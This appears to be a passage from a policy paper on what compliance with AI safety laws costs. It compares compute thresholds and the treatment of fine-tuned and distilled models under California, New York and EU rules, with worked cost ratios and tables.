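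Three kinds of task would stay expensive. An agent cannot physically guard a data centre, and it cannot shorten a waiting period that the law sets in months. Some work also needs people, such as tests in which human experts try to misuse a model, and the Illinois audit, whose report a lead auditor has to sign.

If automation removed 80% of the per-model cost in the first example, the ratio for ten updates would fall from 4.8% to 1.6%, close to the 1.4% for a single update (own arithmetic; the 80% is invented). Automation would also lower the fixed cost, but it would help most when a developer releases often and has to repeat the same tests.

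It is uncertain when the tools will exist, and if a law takes effect before they do, companies pay the full price in the meantime. The paper therefore proposes an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until compliance is cheap. In its example, a law on exporting dangerous models would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify the models the law covers. The system would have to have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, be available to every covered company on fair terms, and cost at most $10,000 per model. All these numbers are placeholders. The example would apply only to models with more than $10 million of training compute, so each check would cost at most 0.1% of the training cost (own arithmetic).

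Such a clause would limit the cost directly, whereas a compute threshold is only meant to ensure that the companies paying it are rich. But the paper acknowledges that the clause could also delay a law until after the danger had arrived. A regulator would have to measure how much the tools save, which the paper predicts will be difficult. It also warns that a few vendors could charge high prices if companies had no alternative, and that the promises made for today's compliance software come from its vendors.

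The prediction that costs will fall also depends on the rules staying the same, which is a strong assumption in Europe. The Code commits developers to a "state-of-the-art" framework and will often require state-of-the-art methods. As tests get cheaper, the state of the art will probably include more of them. Developers might then spend the same money on testing each release more thoroughly, which would make the models safer but leave the ratio unchanged.

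## How fine-tuned and distilled models change the ratio

The supporters' argument about cost is weakest for the many companies that modify a model someone else trained, because, unlike a developer updating its own model, they didn't pay for the original training. A company might spend $50,000 modifying a model that cost its original developer $104 million to train. The Future Society's estimate of $1.53 million for compliance at 10^26 operations is 1.5% of the original developer's training cost but about 31 times the modifier's cost (own arithmetic). No plausible saving on paperwork would close that gap, so the most important question for the modifier is whether the law applies to it at all.

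### Why derivatives are cheap

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data, for example to improve its mathematics. It involves the same kind of operations as the original training, but far fewer. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos cite research showing that it typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For Clark's $104 million run, those shares are about $1 million and $10,400 (own arithmetic). Fine-tuning is also very common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

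In distillation, a developer records the answers of an existing model, the teacher, to a large number of prompts, then trains a new model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student is usually smaller, so each step of its training takes fewer operations. The teacher's answers also reflect its own much more expensive training, so the developer doesn't have to pay for all of that learning again. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models performed as well as ordinary ones trained with two and a half times as much compute.

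### Who counts as the developer

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a fine-tuned model became a covered model in its own right only if it started from a covered model and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill did not apply to anyone who spent less and had not trained a covered model, apart from some whistleblower protections and the rules for operators of very large computer clusters.

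The legislature changed this limit several times. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an earlier draft that set it at 25% of the original model's training compute. The June 2024 version used the fixed number of operations but did not yet include the $10 million test, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $31 million, so the $10 million test would have made no difference at first. It would have started to matter once the price of an operation fell by about two thirds, which takes a little under three years if operations per dollar grow 49% a year. After that, it would have kept a covered fine-tuner's compliance ratio below about 15%, using The Future Society's estimate (own arithmetic).

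SB 1047 left much of the responsibility for smaller modifications with the original developer, which had to test whether derivatives of its model posed an unreasonable risk and explain how its tests dealt with later changes. The cost therefore fell on the company with the $104 million budget. However, the bill's list of derivatives included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so imperfect drafting seems to have left out cheaper fine-tunes, which are the most common kind.

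Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its "provider", and so takes on the AI Act's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* there is "little doubt" that companies will go to court over who counts as a provider.

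If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 operations, or about $3.5 million at Clark's price. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about $35,000 (own arithmetic). A third of the compute for a 10^26 model costs about $35 million, so a modifier of such a model that can't find out or estimate the original figure becomes a provider after spending a tenth as much.

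The Commission requires a modifier's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data to cover only the modification. This saves little if the original model has systemic risk. Documentation accounts for at most €30,000 of The Future Society's €1.41 million estimate of compliance costs, and most of the rest is for evaluations. A modifier of such a model must also notify the Commission and meet the obligations for systemic-risk models, and the guidelines mention no similar limit on those obligations.

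The Commission set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The one-third rule is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a model has changed, but a poor guide to what the modifier can afford. A company could spend $300 million modifying a 10^27 FLOP model without reaching a third, while one that spent $3.6 million on a model just above 10^25 FLOP would exceed it. If a modifier at the one-third mark and the original developer pay the same compliance bill, the modifier's compliance ratio is three times the developer's (own arithmetic).

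For distilled models, the Commission counts the compute the teacher uses to generate training data, including answers the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter, but only for large developers. According to Gluck's summary, the $5 million test for distilled models applied only if the teacher was a frontier model and the developer also exceeded the $100 million aggregate threshold. A start-up that distilled models for $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to exceed that threshold (own arithmetic). The clause therefore mainly stopped large developers from treating smaller versions of their best models as exempt. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the amended act, the definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause.

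### Fine-tuning an open model under the state laws

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act appears to have a separate test for developers who modify existing models. Both count the original training run together with later modifications, and Morrison Foerster describes the New York act as including modifications to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose a small firm downloads a model with publicly available weights, which another company trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and spends $50,000 fine-tuning it. If the firm has to count the original run, its model exceeds the threshold, and the firm might be a frontier developer.

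The definitions better support the opposite reading. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the definition of a frontier developer as an entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, which poorly describes a firm that contributed about 0.05% of the compute. Gluck's summary of the definition also refers to the computing power the person intends to use, which suggests that the developer must plan to use 10^26 operations itself. On this reading, the cumulative count stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large training run into a smaller run and a long period of fine-tuning, but it does not affect others who download the model.

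Lawyers' summaries do little to resolve the question. JD Supra's *California SB 53* describes the threshold as "including cumulative compute across initial training and subsequent fine-tuning", which a cautious firm could read as covering its own $50,000 of fine-tuning. Morrison Foerster advises companies that develop foundation models to assess whether they qualify as frontier developers, but does not discuss firms that modify another company's model.

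If the broad reading were correct, the small firm would have to meet the lower tier's duties. A basic transparency report would cost $8,000, or 16% of the fine-tuning budget, if it took the 40 hours guessed earlier. The hypothetical $200,000 a year for all of these duties would be four times that budget (own arithmetic).

Under the broad reading, a bank with $20 billion in revenue that fine-tuned the same model for its call centre would become a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bank could easily pay a $1.53 million compliance bill, but it would be unlikely to pay it for a $50,000 project. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it probably did not intend this reading.

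Under the narrow reading, though, nobody has to publish a transparency report for a modified open model if the firm that modified it isn't a frontier developer. SB 53 does not impose downstream liability on the original developer, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains in a comparison with SB 1047.

### Three cases at Clark's prices

The table shows how these rules apply to two modifications of a model trained with 10^26 operations and to a distilled model trained with 9.5 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. It assumes that the modifier has trained no other large models, that the distilled model's teacher is a frontier model, and that the heavier duties cost $1.53 million for a 10^26 model (own arithmetic).

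| | $50,000 of fine-tuning | Modification just over a third | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4.8 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Cost | $50,000 | $35 million | $9.9 million |
| SB 1047, final text | Not covered | Covered: 4.4% | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Not covered | Covered: 4.4% | Only the duties for all general-purpose models |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Probably not covered; if covered, 16% for a basic report | Probably not covered; if covered, up to 4.4% | Not covered |
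| RAISE Act, as first passed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless the developer's total exceeds $100 million |

A developer that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning would need about 70 times as much compute to reach even the European Commission's substitute figure for systemic-risk models, so it hardly needs legal advice to confirm that it isn't a provider in Europe. In California and New York, its position depends on the wording of the definitions, and legal advice could easily cost a noticeable share of the $50,000.

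The fine-tuner is more likely to count as a provider in Europe if it starts from a much smaller model. For a general-purpose model trained with just over 10^23 operations, a third of the training compute costs about $35,000, so a firm that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning becomes a provider. The same is true if the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold and the firm cannot know or estimate its training compute. Such a firm has only the duties that apply to ordinary general-purpose models. Full documentation at €30,000 would still be about 65% of its fine-tuning budget, although documenting only the modification should cost much less.

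For the $35 million modification, a ratio of 4.4% fits the supporters' argument reasonably well. The company could afford to comply, but the American laws probably don't cover it because it uses only a third of 10^26 operations itself. The European rule does cover it, but also covers companies with much less money. A modification that uses a third of a 10^25 model's compute costs about $3.5 million, and The Future Society's lower estimate of $1.06 million is 31% of that. If a company spends the same $3.5 million modifying a 10^26 model and can't estimate the original compute, the ratio is 44%. The company therefore has a strong reason to produce an estimate, and the Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30%.

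If the heavier European duties applied to the distilled model, they would cost about 11% as much as its training. Because the model is just below the compute threshold, the developer owes none of them unless the Commission designates the model. But the duties could apply if the teacher's compute also counts. If training the student took 8 × 10^24 operations and generating private training data with the teacher took another 3 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the same data were public, the developer could leave out the teacher's operations, and the total would be 8 × 10^24 (own arithmetic for both totals).

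### The way round the threshold

Exempting derivatives protects small firms, but it may also let capable models escape the law. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The resulting model might match the abilities of a covered model while the compute that the law counts stays below the threshold. SB 1047 had this kind of gap because it counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already covered.

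Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. Models' test results vary by about 1% from chance alone, so they treat 2% as the smallest improvement that is clearly real. They use a scaling law to estimate that this improvement takes about 14.4% more training compute, which they round up to 15%.

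Not every measurable improvement is dangerous, and little compute can be enough to produce one that is. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research in which fine-tuning with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved a model's performance on particular tasks. A 15% test would therefore exclude ordinary fine-tuners but miss some of the most important changes.

For distillation and similar methods of reusing a model, they propose either covering every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lowering the threshold for these models by the amount of compute that reuse saves, which they put at up to a factor of ten. The next table shows the smallest project each proposal could cover and what compliance would cost as a share of that project's cost, based on The Future Society's estimates for models of different sizes (own arithmetic).

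| Proposal | Smallest project covered | Its cost | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count fine-tuning above 15% of a 10^26 model | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | $15.6 million | 9.8% |
| Tenfold lower threshold, United States | 10^25 FLOP | $10.4 million | 10% |
| Tenfold lower threshold, EU | 10^24 FLOP | $1.04 million | 85% |
| Any student of a teacher above the threshold | No minimum; here, a $50,000 student | $50,000 | About 18 times the cost |

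The factor of ten looks high because it is based largely on how much smaller some students are than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable. The experiments above found a saving of 60%, which would put the adjusted thresholds at 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^24 operations. The smallest covered project would then cost about $42 million in the United States and $4.2 million in Europe, and compliance would cost about 4% and 25% of those amounts (own arithmetic).

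Pistillo and Villalobos did not expect a lower threshold to be burdensome, because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 above 10^24. These counts suggest that regulators could cope with the extra work, but don't show that the additional developers could afford to comply. Pistillo and Villalobos also concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow quickly, and mention Orca, a distilled model that a team of six built.

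A rule based on the teacher model needs a minimum cost to spare teams like that. The original RAISE Act had one, and it also covered only developers whose total spending exceeded $100 million. A $1.53 million compliance bill would have been at most 1.5% of that total (own arithmetic). However, a company with $90 million to spend could have distilled another developer's frontier model without having any obligations under the act.
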